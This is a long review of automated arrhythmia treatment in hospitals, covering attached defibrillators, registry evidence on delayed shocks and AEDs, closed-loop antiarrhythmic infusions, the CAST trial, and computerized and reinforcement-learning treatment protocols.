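A device that is already attached can shock a patient in ventricular fibrillation (VF) in well under a minute, and hospital staff often take longer. The faster shock probably saves some patients' lives, but no trial has shown that it does. A rough calculation from registry data gives about one extra survivor for every hundred cardiac arrests. The number is small mainly because most arrests in hospital begin with a rhythm that a shock can't treat.

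### How long hospital patients wait

The main evidence on delay comes from an American registry of hospital resuscitations. In *Delayed time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (2008), Paul Chan and colleagues analyzed 6,789 patients whose first recorded rhythm was VF or pulseless VT. Guidelines recommended a shock within two minutes. The median time was one minute, according to NEJM Clinician, but 30.1% of patients waited more than two. Of these patients, 22.2% left hospital alive, compared with 39.3% of those shocked sooner. Survival also fell with each further minute of delay, so the result doesn't depend on the two-minute cutoff.

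The patients who waited also differed in other ways. Delays were more common at night and at weekends, in small hospitals, on unmonitored wards, and among people admitted for something other than heart disease. Black patients were also more likely to wait too long. Healio (2008) reported that the researchers could not tell whether the location and quality of the hospitals or unequal care caused this.

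Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the result. Before adjustment, the odds of survival after a delayed shock were 0.44 times the odds after a prompt one; after adjustment, they were 0.48 times. At the adjusted ratio, a group with 39.3% survival after prompt shocks would have about 24% after delayed ones, a gap of nearly 16 percentage points, compared with 17 in the raw figures. But the registry could not record how long patients had been in VF before anyone noticed. Some had probably been in it for a while, and they would have done worse however fast the staff then responded.

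An automatic device would remove the wait for someone who is able and allowed to give the shock. In an interview for HMP Global Learning Network's *Delayed Defibrillation* (2008), Chan said he thought this was the longest wait. He said that 80 to 85% of the arrests occurred in intensive care or on wards with continuous monitoring, so finding the patient was seldom the problem.

The study applies less directly to intensive care than this suggests, though. It excluded patients on continuous infusions of adrenaline or of rhythm drugs such as amiodarone, and many of the sickest ICU patients receive one or the other. It also excluded arrests during surgery and heart procedures.

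*Hospital variation in time to defibrillation after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Chan, Nichol and colleagues, 2009) covered 7,479 patients in 200 hospitals. The adjusted share of delayed shocks ranged from 2.4% to 50.9% across hospitals, according to NEJM Clinician, and the odds of a delay were about half as high in intensive care. Apart from that, only the number of beds clearly predicted how well a hospital did. A hospital with 2.4% of shocks delayed would gain almost nothing from automation, and it achieved that rate with people and ordinary equipment.

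All these times come from medical records, where the minutes can be wrong. In 18 mock emergencies run by Cusnir and colleagues, staff took nearly three minutes on average to deliver a shock, including 76 seconds before they responded to the arrhythmia. The registry's median was one minute. A few very slow responses can raise an average without moving a median, and 18 drills is a small sample, but the difference fits Stewart's complaint that published response times are too short.

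If the errors in the recorded times are roughly random, the registry data understate the harm from delay, because some patients who waited are counted in the prompt group and vice versa. Chan also pointed out that hospitals in the registry were already working on their response times, so the rate of delays elsewhere may be higher than 30%.

### What a minute is worth

Supporters of automatic shocks say that survival falls by 7 to 10% for each minute a shock is delayed. That figure comes from ambulance records of people who collapsed outside hospital, many of whom had no chest compressions before the crew arrived. Compressions keep some blood moving and slow the decline. Hospital staff can usually start them quickly, so a minute's delay may reduce survival less there.

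It is also unclear what the percentage is a percentage of. Cusnir and colleagues write that survival decreases by 10% a minute, while Ali and colleagues write that the likelihood of death increases by 7 to 10%. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of surviving and the shock comes a minute late:

- If survival falls by a tenth of its value, the chance drops to 36%.
- If the risk of death rises by a tenth of its value, the chance drops to 34%.
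- If survival falls by ten percentage points, the chance drops to 30%.

A "10%" fall in the chance of survival each minute can mean a tenth of the remaining chance or ten percentage points, and the difference grows with time. If the chance starts at 40%, after four minutes it is 26% under the first reading and zero under the second. Anyone who multiplies minutes saved by "10%" to estimate lives saved has to choose between these readings, and that choice can change the estimate more than the device does.

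The review *Treating critical supraventricular and ventricular arrhythmias* describes 105 people who developed VF in casinos and were treated by rescuers with AEDs. Among those whose collapse someone saw, 74% survived if the shock came within three minutes and 49% if it came later. On average, the first AED shock came after three and a half minutes and paramedics arrived after almost ten, so the AEDs saved more than six minutes. An automatic device in an ICU may save less time, because a nurse may already be in the room.

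Faster shocks made no visible difference to survival in one group of hospital patients. *Association Between Time to Defibrillation and Survival in Pediatric In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 477 children whose first recorded rhythm was shockable. Their chance of survival fell by about 1% of its value with each minute of delay, with a margin of error from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. A loss of 7 to 10% of the remaining chance each minute therefore looks unlikely for these children. The result may not carry over to adults, because children's hearts more often stop as a result of another illness. About a fifth of the children were already receiving compressions when they lost their pulse.

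HCPLive's *Epinephrine Before Defibrillation In Cardiac Arrest Linked To Poor Outcomes* reports that, in newer American registry data on adults, more than one patient in four received adrenaline before the first shock, although guidelines put the shock first. Those patients were less likely to survive. An automatic device would give the shock first, but some of these patients may have had adrenaline first because the defibrillator was slow to arrive.

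HCPLive reported that in 2020, delayed shocks were 30% more common in patients with Covid-19, and survival was about a third lower. If staff were slow because they had to put on protective clothing, a device already attached to the patient would have helped. It could not have closed the whole survival gap, because patients with Covid-19 did worse even when they were treated on time.

### How AEDs spread through hospitals before the evidence

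Stewart's *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital* traces the history of hospital AEDs, the earlier attempt to speed up shocks. Several leaders of the American Heart Association learned in the mid-1980s that hospital shocks often came late. By the 1990s, the association was promoting AEDs as the answer in its training materials, before it had formally endorsed them. Stewart calls the outcome a "medical reversal", in which better evidence contradicts a treatment that has already become standard.

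The early hospital studies were encouraging but weak. Two reported good survival with AEDs but had no comparison group. A third compared a hospital before and after it installed the devices, and survival from shockable rhythms rose from 4 of 176 patients to 10 of 64. But the hospital had also run an intensive education programme, which may have contributed to the rise, and staff may have performed better because they knew they were being studied. Ali and colleagues credit what seems to be the same programme with a 14-fold increase in survival, about twice the roughly sevenfold increase in those counts.

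American hospitals bought more than 50,000 AEDs between 2003 and 2008, according to Medical Xpress' *Use of AEDs in hospitals for cardiac arrest* (2010).

The first large comparison came after most of that money had been spent. Chan, Krumholz and colleagues (2010), in *Automated external defibrillators and survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest*, examined 11,695 arrests in 204 hospitals that had put AEDs on their general wards. Staff used an AED in 38.6% of the arrests. The last column shows the ratio of the chance of survival with an AED to the chance without one, adjusted for the patient and the hospital, where 1 means no difference.

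| First rhythm | Patients | Survived, AED used | Survived, no AED | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shockable | 2,079 (17.8%) | 38.4% | 39.8% | 1.00 (0.88–1.13) |
| Not shockable | 9,616 (82.2%) | 10.4% | 15.4% | 0.74 (0.65–0.83) |
| All | 11,695 | 16.3% | 19.3% | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) |

AEDs made no detectable difference for patients with shockable rhythms, the group they were meant to help, and the much larger group with other rhythms did worse. The interval for shockable rhythms extends up to 1.13, so the result does not rule out a gain of about five percentage points.

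The harm probably comes from the pause in compressions while the AED analyzes the heart rhythm. Chan put this pause at up to 45 to 50 seconds, according to MDedge's *AHA* (2010). *Cardiac Arrest*, a review of resuscitation technology, reports that manual compressions produce at best 30% of normal blood flow, that the pressure collapses within seconds when they stop, and that it takes several more compressions to rebuild it. Outside hospital, the pause leads to a shock much more often, because 45 to 71% of patients there have a shockable rhythm.

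The American Heart Association answered in 2013 that hospitals had probably placed AEDs where the resuscitation team was slow to arrive, so patients there would have done badly anyway. Stewart objects that the results were the same in monitored and unmonitored units. Chan and colleagues had also compared patients within the same unit, and separately matched patients who were about equally likely to be treated with an AED, and found the same pattern each time.

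These checks don't exclude every bias. On the same ward, nurses may use the AED when they are alone, while a doctor may choose the manual defibrillator, and matching by ward would not remove that difference. But poorer care in general should have lowered survival from shockable rhythms too, unless faster shocks offset it. The pause in compressions is a simpler explanation for the pattern.

Danish data are somewhat more favourable to AEDs. *Distribution and use of automated external defibrillators* (Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2022) covered 3,204 cardiac arrests, with AEDs used in 13%. Patients were 28% more likely to regain circulation if someone had analysed the rhythm before the resuscitation team arrived. The advantage was at least as large for rhythms that a shock can't treat, which would be odd if faster shocks were the reason. Staff who check the rhythm early may be better at resuscitation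 or may give adrenaline sooner. For AEDs alone, the estimated advantage was 9%, and the true figure could easily be zero. Only 11 of the 414 uses of an AED were in intensive care or anaesthesia departments.

The pauses may also have become shorter since Chan's data, which end in 2008. The Research Center for Emergency Medicine's *Manual vs. Automated Defibrillators* describes a newer Danish study in which pauses were still shorter with manual devices. Medical Dialogues' *Electrifying Insights* (2025) puts the differences at 3.2 seconds for reading the rhythm and 7.9 seconds around the shock. The Danish researchers still support ward staff using AEDs in the first minutes.

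Current British guidance is similar. Resuscitation Council UK wants all hospital staff to be able to defibrillate, with an AED if necessary. It reserves manual defibrillators for people who can identify the rhythm within five seconds and deliver a shock while pausing compressions for less than five seconds. If they arrive when an AED is already in use, they should follow its prompts and switch to a manual defibrillator during a two-minute round of compressions.

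### Why the harm may not carry over to an attached device

An AECD needs no pause in chest compressions for its first analysis, so the harm seen in the registry should mostly not apply to the first minutes of an arrest treated with an AECD.

The registry is also a poor test of whether speed helps. Someone still had to find the patient, fetch the AED and attach the pads, so the AED may have saved no time over a manual defibrillator equally close by. The lack of benefit in shockable rhythms is therefore weak evidence about whether a device that shocks within a minute of cardiac arrest would help.

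Automatic treatment becomes harder if the first shock fails, because staff will then be doing compressions, which distort the ECG. Resuscitation Council UK recommends a single shock followed by two minutes of compressions. It allows up to three shocks in a row when staff witness the arrest on a monitor and have a defibrillator immediately available, whereas the Powerheart could be set to give nine. The council also warns against shocking during manual compressions because of the danger to the rescuer, so an automatic device needs some way to stop firing once staff have their hands on the patient's chest.

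Software that reads heart rhythms during chest compressions may reduce the need for pauses. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* describes a commercial AED program that was used in 890 arrests outside hospital. It reached a decision during compressions in 70% of analyses, and rescuers had to stop for the other 30%. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a similar program, which needed a pause in about 28% of analyses. The American Heart Association still considers the effectiveness of reading rhythms during compressions unproven.

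People may also behave differently around a machine. Stærk and colleagues mention a study in which AED users lost time by listening to the full spoken instructions before attaching the pads. A nurse treating a patient on an AECD might likewise delay compressions to see what the device will do, which would bring back some of the harm.

### The possible gain per hundred arrests

The registry figures allow a rough estimate of what removing the delay could achieve. Of 100 hospital arrests, 17.8 begin with a shockable rhythm. If 30.1% of those patients wait more than two minutes, that makes about 5.4 people. If a prompt shock raised their survival from 22.2% to 39.3%, a gain of 17.1 percentage points, the result would be:

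0.178 × 0.301 × 0.171 ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9 extra survivors per 100 arrests

The American Heart Association estimates that about one hospitalised adult in 100 has a cardiac arrest. A hospital that attached a device to every adult patient might therefore save one extra life for roughly every 11,000 admissions.

This is only an illustration, and the answer moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Extra survivors per 100 arrests |
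|---|---|
| Registry figures as they stand | 0.9 |
| Survival gap after adjustment (about 16 points) | 0.8 |
| Delay causes only half of the gap | 0.5 |
| Delays as in intensive care (about 18% of shocks) | 0.6 |
| Hospital with the fewest delays (2.4%) | 0.07 |
| Hospital with the most delays (50.9%) | 1.5 |

The intensive care row is especially rough because it applies the halved odds of a delay to the overall rate of 30.1%, which already includes ICU patients. All the rows also combine shares from different groups of patients and assume that the device is attached, works every time and does no harm.

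The calculation leaves out the possibility that patients who already get their shock within two minutes would do better if it came after 20 seconds. They account for about 12 of every 100 arrests, so raising their survival rate by five percentage points would add 0.6 survivors per 100 arrests. But an AECD programmed to wait 30 seconds, as in Atlanta, could be slower than a nurse standing next to a defibrillator.

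The possible harm is larger than the expected gain. Chan and colleagues' adjusted figures for non-shockable rhythms imply about four fewer survivors per 100 such patients when staff used an AED, or a little over three per 100 arrests of all kinds. If an attached device disrupted compressions even a third as much as an AED, it could cancel the whole expected gain.

### A trial that could settle it

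Stewart thinks a randomised trial of hospital AEDs is practically impossible because researchers could not withhold an accepted treatment during an emergency, and almost no hospitals without AEDs remain for comparison. Neither obstacle applies to AECDs. Hardly any hospital uses them, and researchers can assign patients to groups before an emergency occurs, as the Atlanta investigators did.

A trial of faster shocks would have to be very large. Based on the registry figures, prompt shocks for everyone would raise survival from shockable arrests from about 34% to 39%. A trial would need about 2,800 shockable arrests to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 1% of patients developed VF, as in the European ICUs that Annane and colleagues studied, it would have to enrol about 280,000 people. At that rate, the 3,000 patients planned for Atlanta would have produced about 30 such arrests.

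Enrolling patients at higher risk would reduce the number needed. If 5% of them had a shockable arrest, about 56,000 patients would be enough. That is still an enormous trial, but it might be feasible if it collected its results through an existing registry. A trial that measured time to the shock would need far fewer patients, but it wouldn't show whether they lived longer.

Such a trial should measure survival with good brain function among everyone assigned to the device, including those who took it off and those whose arrest began with a rhythm it could not treat. It should also record every mistaken shock and every pause in compressions, using times from synchronised device clocks because staff can't reliably note times during a resuscitation.

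## Automatic drug treatment of abnormal rhythms

No hospital seems to use a closed-loop infusion of a rhythm drug in routine care. Engineers built such systems in the 1980s and tested them on dogs and about two dozen patients, but most later work has been on software that suggests a treatment for a clinician to approve. Automatic infusion is difficult partly because a drug takes time to act and can't be withdrawn once it is in the blood. Choosing the right target is even harder. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), drugs suppressed abnormal beats as doctors intended but more than doubled the number of deaths.

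### How a drug loop overshoots

An infused drug acts more slowly than a shock, which succeeds or fails within seconds. The drug has to build up in the blood and then change how the heart behaves, and the previous dose is still acting when the controller chooses the next one. Even landiolol, a beta-blocker that wears off within minutes, takes time to work. *Hemodynamic Changes Following Landiolol Initiation in Patients With Critical Illness* cites experiments on healthy volunteers in which the effect appeared within 16 minutes and the heart rate then kept falling gradually.

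Patients also respond differently to the same drug. *Hemodynamic and Rhythmologic Effects of Push-Dose Landiolol in Critical Care* describes 49 injections in 30 patients with a sudden fast rhythm from above the ventricles. The drug slowed the heart in 41% of cases, restored a normal rhythm in 27% and had no effect in 33%. A controller therefore has to work out each patient's dose during treatment.

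Pharmacologists often start with a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed tank:

dC/dt = R ÷ V − k × C

C is the concentration of the drug, R the infusion rate, V the volume the drug spreads through, and k the fraction the body removes per unit of time. At a constant infusion rate, the concentration rises towards R ÷ (k × V), and the remaining difference halves with each half-life. If a patient's liver or kidneys clear the drug half as fast as normal, the same infusion eventually produces twice the concentration.

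A simple feedback rule adjusts the infusion in proportion to the error:

new rate = old rate + gain × (measured heart rate − target)

Suppose a patient in atrial fibrillation (AF) has a heart rate of 150 beats per minute and the target is 110. A hypothetical drug has a half-life of ten minutes, and each unit in the blood lowers the heart rate by 10, so the patient needs a level of 4. The infusion rate is scaled so that a steady rate of 4 eventually produces a level of 4. Every ten minutes, the controller raises the rate by half a unit for each 10 beats above the target, or lowers it by the same amount for each 10 beats below.

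At the start, the heart rate is 40 above the target, so the controller sets the infusion rate to 2. Ten minutes later, the blood level is 1. If the heart responds immediately, its rate is now 140, and the controller raises the infusion rate to 3.5. The table compares this case with one in which the heart responds to the blood level from 20 minutes earlier.

| Minutes | Heart rate, immediate response | Heart rate, 20-minute lag | Heart rate, 20-minute lag and a quarter of the gain |
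|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 20 | 128 | 150 | 150 |
| 40 | 110 | 125 | 144 |
| 60 | 106 | 91 | 135 |
| 80 | 108 | 74 | 126 |
| 100 | 110 | 85 | 120 |
| 120 | 110 | 113 | 115 |
| 150 | 110 | 141 | 111 |

With the lag, the controller detects no improvement for 20 minutes and keeps raising the infusion. By the time the heart rate passes the target, at about 50 minutes, the infusion is twice the correct rate. The heart rate falls to 74, the controller cuts the drug back too far, and the heart rate climbs to 141. A heart rate of 74 is harmless in itself, but the drug's blood level peaks at nearly twice what the patient needed, and beta-blockers also weaken the heartbeat and can lower blood pressure. Reducing the gain to a quarter prevents the overshoot, but the heart rate then takes about two hours to get close to the target.

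The lag also weakens human supervision. If a nurse switched off the pump at 50 minutes, when the heart rate was 108 and everything looked fine, the rate would still fall to 79 over the next 20 minutes. Cancelling a shock before it fires prevents all of its effects, but a nurse who stops an infusion still has to manage the drug already in the patient. Some drugs last far longer than the one in this example. Amiodarone, a common choice for AF, stays in the body for weeks.

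A better controller would use the compartment model to account for drug that has not yet taken effect. This helps only if the model fits the patient, and a critically ill patient's circulation and kidney function may change during the infusion.

### Lidocaine, and a pump that treated atrial fibrillation

Lidocaine was an obvious candidate for early experiments because doctors already gave it by infusion to suppress premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that start in the ventricles. A monitor can count these beats, so a controller can adjust the infusion to reach a target count.

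The first task was to find out how the number of extra beats responds to the drug. In *Modeling the Rate of Premature Ventricular Contractions*, Jannett and Sheppard (1987) switched the infusion between rates in a random-looking pattern in dogs with damaged heart muscle, then fitted equations to the change in extra beats. A first-order model was adequate in eight of ten runs. This is the simplest kind, in which the next value depends on the last value and the infusion. The other two runs needed a more complex model. Because the modelling was done after the experiments, the study prepared for closed-loop control but did not test it.

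*Strategies for automated lidocaine infusion* (Jannett and Kay, 1992) describes two ways to control the delivery of lidocaine. The first targets a chosen blood concentration and corrects itself using occasional blood tests. It can keep the drug within a safe range but doesn't account for whether the drug is working. The second adjusts the infusion to reduce extra heartbeats to 30 an hour, and limits the infusion rate so that the predicted concentration stays within bounds.

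Those limits matter because lidocaine does not work in everyone. If a patient's extra beats did not respond, a controller without limits would keep increasing the dose until it caused confusion or seizures. The same would happen if the monitor mislabelled normal wide beats as ventricular, a common error in San Francisco. But the limit depends on a predicted concentration, so a patient who clears lidocaine unusually slowly could still exceed it between blood tests.

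A group in Chicago treated AF instead. In *Development of an automatic implanted drug infusion system*, Arzbaecher and Bump (1988) wanted to replace daily tablets with a pump that would deliver a drug only when the arrhythmia occurred, sparing patients long-term side effects. Their prototype was a personal computer connected to an ordinary bedside intravenous pump. When the computer detected the arrhythmia, it ran an infusion calculated to bring the drug rapidly to a therapeutic level and hold it there.

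Arzbaecher and Bump tested automatic drug treatment in five dogs and in 24 patients undergoing catheter studies of their heart rhythm. Drug levels reached the therapeutic range immediately and stayed well controlled for 30 to 60 minutes. Atrial fibrillation (AF) ended within 15 minutes in all five dogs and in seven of the eight patients in whom doctors had induced it. This is encouraging, but AF that has just been induced can stop by itself, and the experiment had no untreated group to show how often that would have happened.

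The project's grant summary, reproduced by Grantome, lists the drugs as procainamide and disopyramide and describes a full loop in which the system detects the fast rhythm, delivers the drug, checks the rhythm again and readjusts. The team had also implanted a miniature version in one dog and used it repeatedly over a month to end induced AF. They planned a portable version for surgical intensive care to treat patients who develop AF after heart operations. Those patients would have been a much harder test than people having a scheduled procedure, because they are often on several other infusions and their blood pressure may already be unstable.

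### A beta-blocker loop in six dogs

Jannett also worked on a system that controlled heart rate with esmolol, another short-acting beta-blocker. Nishikawa, Uemura and colleagues (2021), in *Development of an automated closed-loop β-blocker delivery system*, point out that it was based only on heart rate, which left a risk that the drug would make the circulation collapse. Their own system instead controls blood pressure and the pressure in the left atrium, and the heart slows as a result.

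The system gives landiolol to reduce the heart's workload. It also gives dextran, a fluid, when the circulation is too empty, and furosemide, a diuretic, when it is too full. It works in four steps:

1. A person sets the target for average arterial pressure and the target for left atrial pressure.
2. The system measures both of these, along with right atrial pressure and the heart's output.
3. From the measurements it calculates how strongly the left ventricle is pumping for a given filling pressure, and how much blood is stretching the vessels.
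4. One controller adjusts landiolol to bring the pumping strength to the required value, while another adjusts the fluid or the diuretic.

The landiolol controller is a proportional-integral controller, a common type. Its output is Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error, where Kp and Ki are fixed gains. The first term responds to the current error, and the second keeps adjusting the dose until the error is zero, as the simple rule in the earlier example does.

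Nishikawa and colleagues gave six dogs heart failure by pacing their hearts at 230 beats a minute for three weeks, then connected them to the system for an hour. The median heart rate fell from 129 to 105, and average arterial pressure fell from 87 to 77 mmHg but never went below 70. The heart muscle used about a fifth less oxygen. The dogs needed very different doses, with the middle half of the average infusion rates ranging from 11 to 38 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The infusion rate rose and then fell in three dogs and kept rising in the other three.

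Nishikawa and colleagues report that both pressures stayed within the acceptable range more than 95% of the time. However, they counted any arterial pressure above the lower limit as acceptable, and any left atrial pressure below the upper limit. The dogs began above their arterial target and close to their atrial one, so a pump that delivered nothing might have scored nearly as well. A better measure is the median gap between the actual and target arterial pressure, which was only 3.1%.

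The heart's output fell by 29%. Lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, did not change significantly, but the experiment used only six animals, so it had little power to detect a rise.

None of the dogs was being treated for an arrhythmia. The surgeons had to open the chest to put a catheter in the left atrium and a flow probe around the aorta, which would not be justified in an ICU patient just to run a drug pump. Some patients don't have an arterial line. A hospital version would have to use less direct signals to estimate most of the quantities measured in the dogs.

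Closed-loop control is more advanced in ventilation. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* describes INTELLiVENT-ASV, a highly automated ventilator system that is already on the market. So regulators and hospitals accept machines that adjust life support by themselves. But a ventilator can sense the gas a patient breathes out and correct a bad setting within a few breaths. A controller for a rhythm drug gets no such quick feedback, and the next trial showed that an improved ECG may not mean the patient is safer.

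### What happened when the drugs hit their target

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many extra ventricular beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed a reasonable way to prevent deaths. CAST tested that idea with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The patients had recently had a heart attack, and their extra beats caused few symptoms or none. Before randomisation, doctors tried the drugs openly on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats, in effect doing by hand what Jannett and Kay's controller would do automatically. Only patients whose arrhythmia fell by 80 to 90% went on to the main trial, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, and researchers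 then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. The final count covers an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

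NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant. It amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive at one year, compared with 95% on placebo.

The investigators could not explain the excess. Less serious events could not have served as a warning, because fainting, non-lethal ventricular tachycardia and worsening heart failure were about equally common in both groups. A controller that monitored extra beats would have received no signal to stop the drug, even if it also checked for these complications.

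The moricizine part continued as CAST-II. Its investigators tried to enrol patients at higher risk, partly by starting treatment 4 to 90 days after the heart attack, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes. They stopped the trial in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

The mistake was to treat extra beats as a cause of death when they may largely have been a sign of a damaged heart. A more precise controller could not have corrected this, because it would have suppressed the beats more consistently and perhaps exposed more patients to the harm.

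### How far that lesson extends to short infusions

CAST tested tablets that people took at home for months, whereas a loop in intensive care might run for an hour, with a monitor attached and a defibrillator nearby. The loop might also treat a sustained arrhythmia that is already lowering the patient's blood pressure, which is a much better reason to give a drug than harmless extra beats. CAST is also poor evidence about beta-blockers such as landiolol, which act differently from the encainide and flecainide it tested.

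Those reasons don't justify dismissing the result, though, because doctors had a similar experience with lidocaine infusions. For years they gave lidocaine after heart attacks to prevent ventricular fibrillation (VF). In an early double-blind trial, none of 107 patients on lidocaine had VF, compared with nine of 105 on placebo, yet mortality was similar. A pooled analysis of 14 randomised trials found that lidocaine reduced the odds of VF by about a third. The odds of early death were about a third higher with lidocaine, although that difference could have been due to chance.

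The later Cochrane review was less favourable even about VF, finding low-quality evidence that preventive lidocaine had little or no effect on either VF or death. Asystole occurred in 35 of 3,393 patients given lidocaine and 14 of 3,443 not given it, but these numbers are small and the evidence is very weak. Still, a drug that prevents one fatal rhythm may cause another, and a controller that tracks only the first would record the treatment as successful even if the second occurred.

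Doctors have not settled on a treatment target for AF. A controller could try to restore a normal rhythm (rhythm control) or leave the patient in AF and slow the ventricles (rate control). Labbé and colleagues make no recommendation between the two for ICU patients who have neither low blood pressure nor fluid on the lungs, except after heart surgery. For patients who have had heart surgery, they cite a trial that randomly assigned 523 stable patients to rate or rhythm control. The median hospital stay was 5.1 days with rate control and 5.0 days with rhythm control, and deaths and serious complications did not differ significantly.

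About a quarter of the patients in each group of that trial departed from their assigned treatment. The main reason was ineffective drugs in the rate-control group and amiodarone's side effects in the rhythm-control group. An automatic infusion would need rules for both situations. It would also need a rule for when to stop a drug that isn't working, because raising the dose would be the wrong response.

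### Software that gives instructions

Alan Morris and his colleagues at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City instead used software that worked out each change in treatment for a clinician at the bedside to accept or refuse. They began with breathing support because they were running a trial of a new treatment for severe lung failure and feared that staff would pay more attention to patients on the new equipment. A detailed protocol for all patients was meant to make the comparison fair.

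A team of 14 doctors and nurses wrote the rules as about 25 pages of flow diagrams, which became roughly 12,000 lines of code. When a new blood-oxygen result arrived, the program issued an instruction, such as raising the inspired oxygen from 50% to 60%. *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation* (Henderson, Crapo and colleagues, 1992) reviewed all 21,347 instructions for the first 80 patients. Staff followed 63.9% of them in the first eight patients, while the team was still fixing the software, and 92.3% in the next 72.

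In a subset of 12 patients, staff followed 97% of the correct instructions and 27% of the incorrect ones. An instruction counted as correct if it matched the paper version of the protocol, so these figures don't show whether the protocol was good for patients. After the first eight patients, most incorrect instructions came from unrepresentative data, often because someone had entered a result late. Staff learned to predict what the program would recommend, which helped them notice when it was working from bad data. They would then correct the record and run the program again.

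Later systems have had similar acceptance rates. Morris, Orme and colleagues (2008), in *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, report that clinicians followed 91 to 98% of an insulin program's instructions, and that the program controlled glucose better than a paper protocol or a simple guideline. In *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*, staff applied 88% of the advice. They did not act on 9%, possibly because nobody had noticed it, and at least partly did the opposite of the remaining 3%. The study suggests that a closed loop could help with the advice that staff miss.

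In an abstract for the *2023 MCBK global meeting*, Morris argues that unaided clinicians fall short because human judgement is limited and biased. He wants software detailed enough that different clinicians with the same information about a patient would take the same action. Treatment can still vary between patients, because the instructions depend on each patient's measurements. But consistency doesn't guarantee better survival. *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (East, Heermann and colleagues, 1999) found no significant difference in survival in a randomised trial of 200 patients at ten American centres, although a trial of that size could easily have missed a modest benefit.

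For a stable patient in AF, a doctor would have time to approve each instruction, but writing the protocol would be harder. The Utah team never managed to write explicit rules for one ordinary decision, whether a patient needed a paralysing drug, and had to leave it to the clinician. Anyone writing a protocol for AF would have a similar problem with rules for deciding whether the fast rhythm is causing the low blood pressure or resulting from it.

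### Policies learned from hospital records

Morris's team wrote their rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program works out its own rules, called a policy, from records of what doctors did and what happened next. The designers define a score, or reward, and the program estimates how much reward each action is likely to bring:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × the best expected Q in the next state

Here s is the patient's state, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Once the program has learned Q, it recommends the action with the highest value.

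*Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that recommends whether to give a patient magnesium, phosphate or potassium, which affects the heart rhythm. It then recommends the route and the dose, and leaves the decision to a clinician. The study used data from 13,234 visits to three Pennsylvania hospitals, dividing each visit into six-hour steps and describing the patient at each step with 52 factors.

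Doctors in those hospitals had ordered 73% of potassium replacements when the patient's level was already normal or high. The learned policy recommended about 62% fewer replacements, with the largest reduction in intravenous ones. It also recommended tablets or liquid by mouth where possible. When the team repeated the analysis on records from a Boston hospital, the policy again recommended fewer replacements, with more given by mouth.

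The reward penalised abnormal potassium levels and the cost of giving potassium, but not arrhythmias or deaths. Doctors often give potassium to patients with normal levels hoping to prevent an arrhythmia, and these results can't show whether they are wrong to do so. The policy may well be an improvement, but like the drugs in CAST, it targets a measurement that may not reflect what happens to the patient.

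Simple rules can also reduce unnecessary potassium replacement. *Green-Lyte*, a November 2026 report from a cancer centre, describes standard criteria for when and how to replace electrolytes. Unlike the learned policy, these criteria were used in the care of real patients, and clinicians could set them aside for patients they did not suit. Replacements fell significantly, and more of them were given by mouth. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the unit could have contributed.

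A policy learned from old records can also misjudge a drug's effect because doctors chose which patients received it. Suppose a beta-blocker has no effect on survival, and 10% of stable patients and 40% of unstable patients die with or without it. If doctors give it to 80 of 100 stable patients and 20 of 100 unstable ones, 16 of the 100 treated patients will die, compared with 34 of the 100 untreated ones. If the records do not show who was unstable, the program will estimate that this useless drug more than halves the death rate, and it may recommend it for the unstable patients from whom doctors had sensibly withheld it.

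Statisticians call this confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), named after the problem, uses a registry of 129,000 stroke patients to evaluate learned policies for drugs that prevent clots. Testing a policy on more records of the same kind does not solve the problem, because the new records omit the same information. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that earlier projects often used methods that could fit a policy too closely to its training data and misjudge how well it would perform. They propose a more careful procedure, but have tested it only in a simulation based on past patients at one hospital.

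Long time steps can also cause problems. A six-hour average can hide a brief fall in blood pressure, or obscure whether a drug was given before or after it. A six-hour step is reasonable for potassium, but far too long for a drug that can lower blood pressure within minutes. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a simulated trial to examine how grouping data into time steps affects safety.

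Using AI to choose a drug for AF is at an earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac, 2026) reviews research up to July 2026 on AI for rhythm drugs in AF generally, not just in intensive care. Some programs predict whether AF will return on a patient's current treatment, and others predict whether a particular drug will cause harm. Researchers have also built computer models of individual patients' hearts to simulate their response to amiodarone.

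To choose between drugs, a program would have to estimate how the same patient would do on each. Scridon and colleagues found no validated evidence that any model can do this, and most of the studies they reviewed were retrospective, limited to one hospital, or proofs of concept. They call for randomised trials and want clinicians to keep overseeing treatment.

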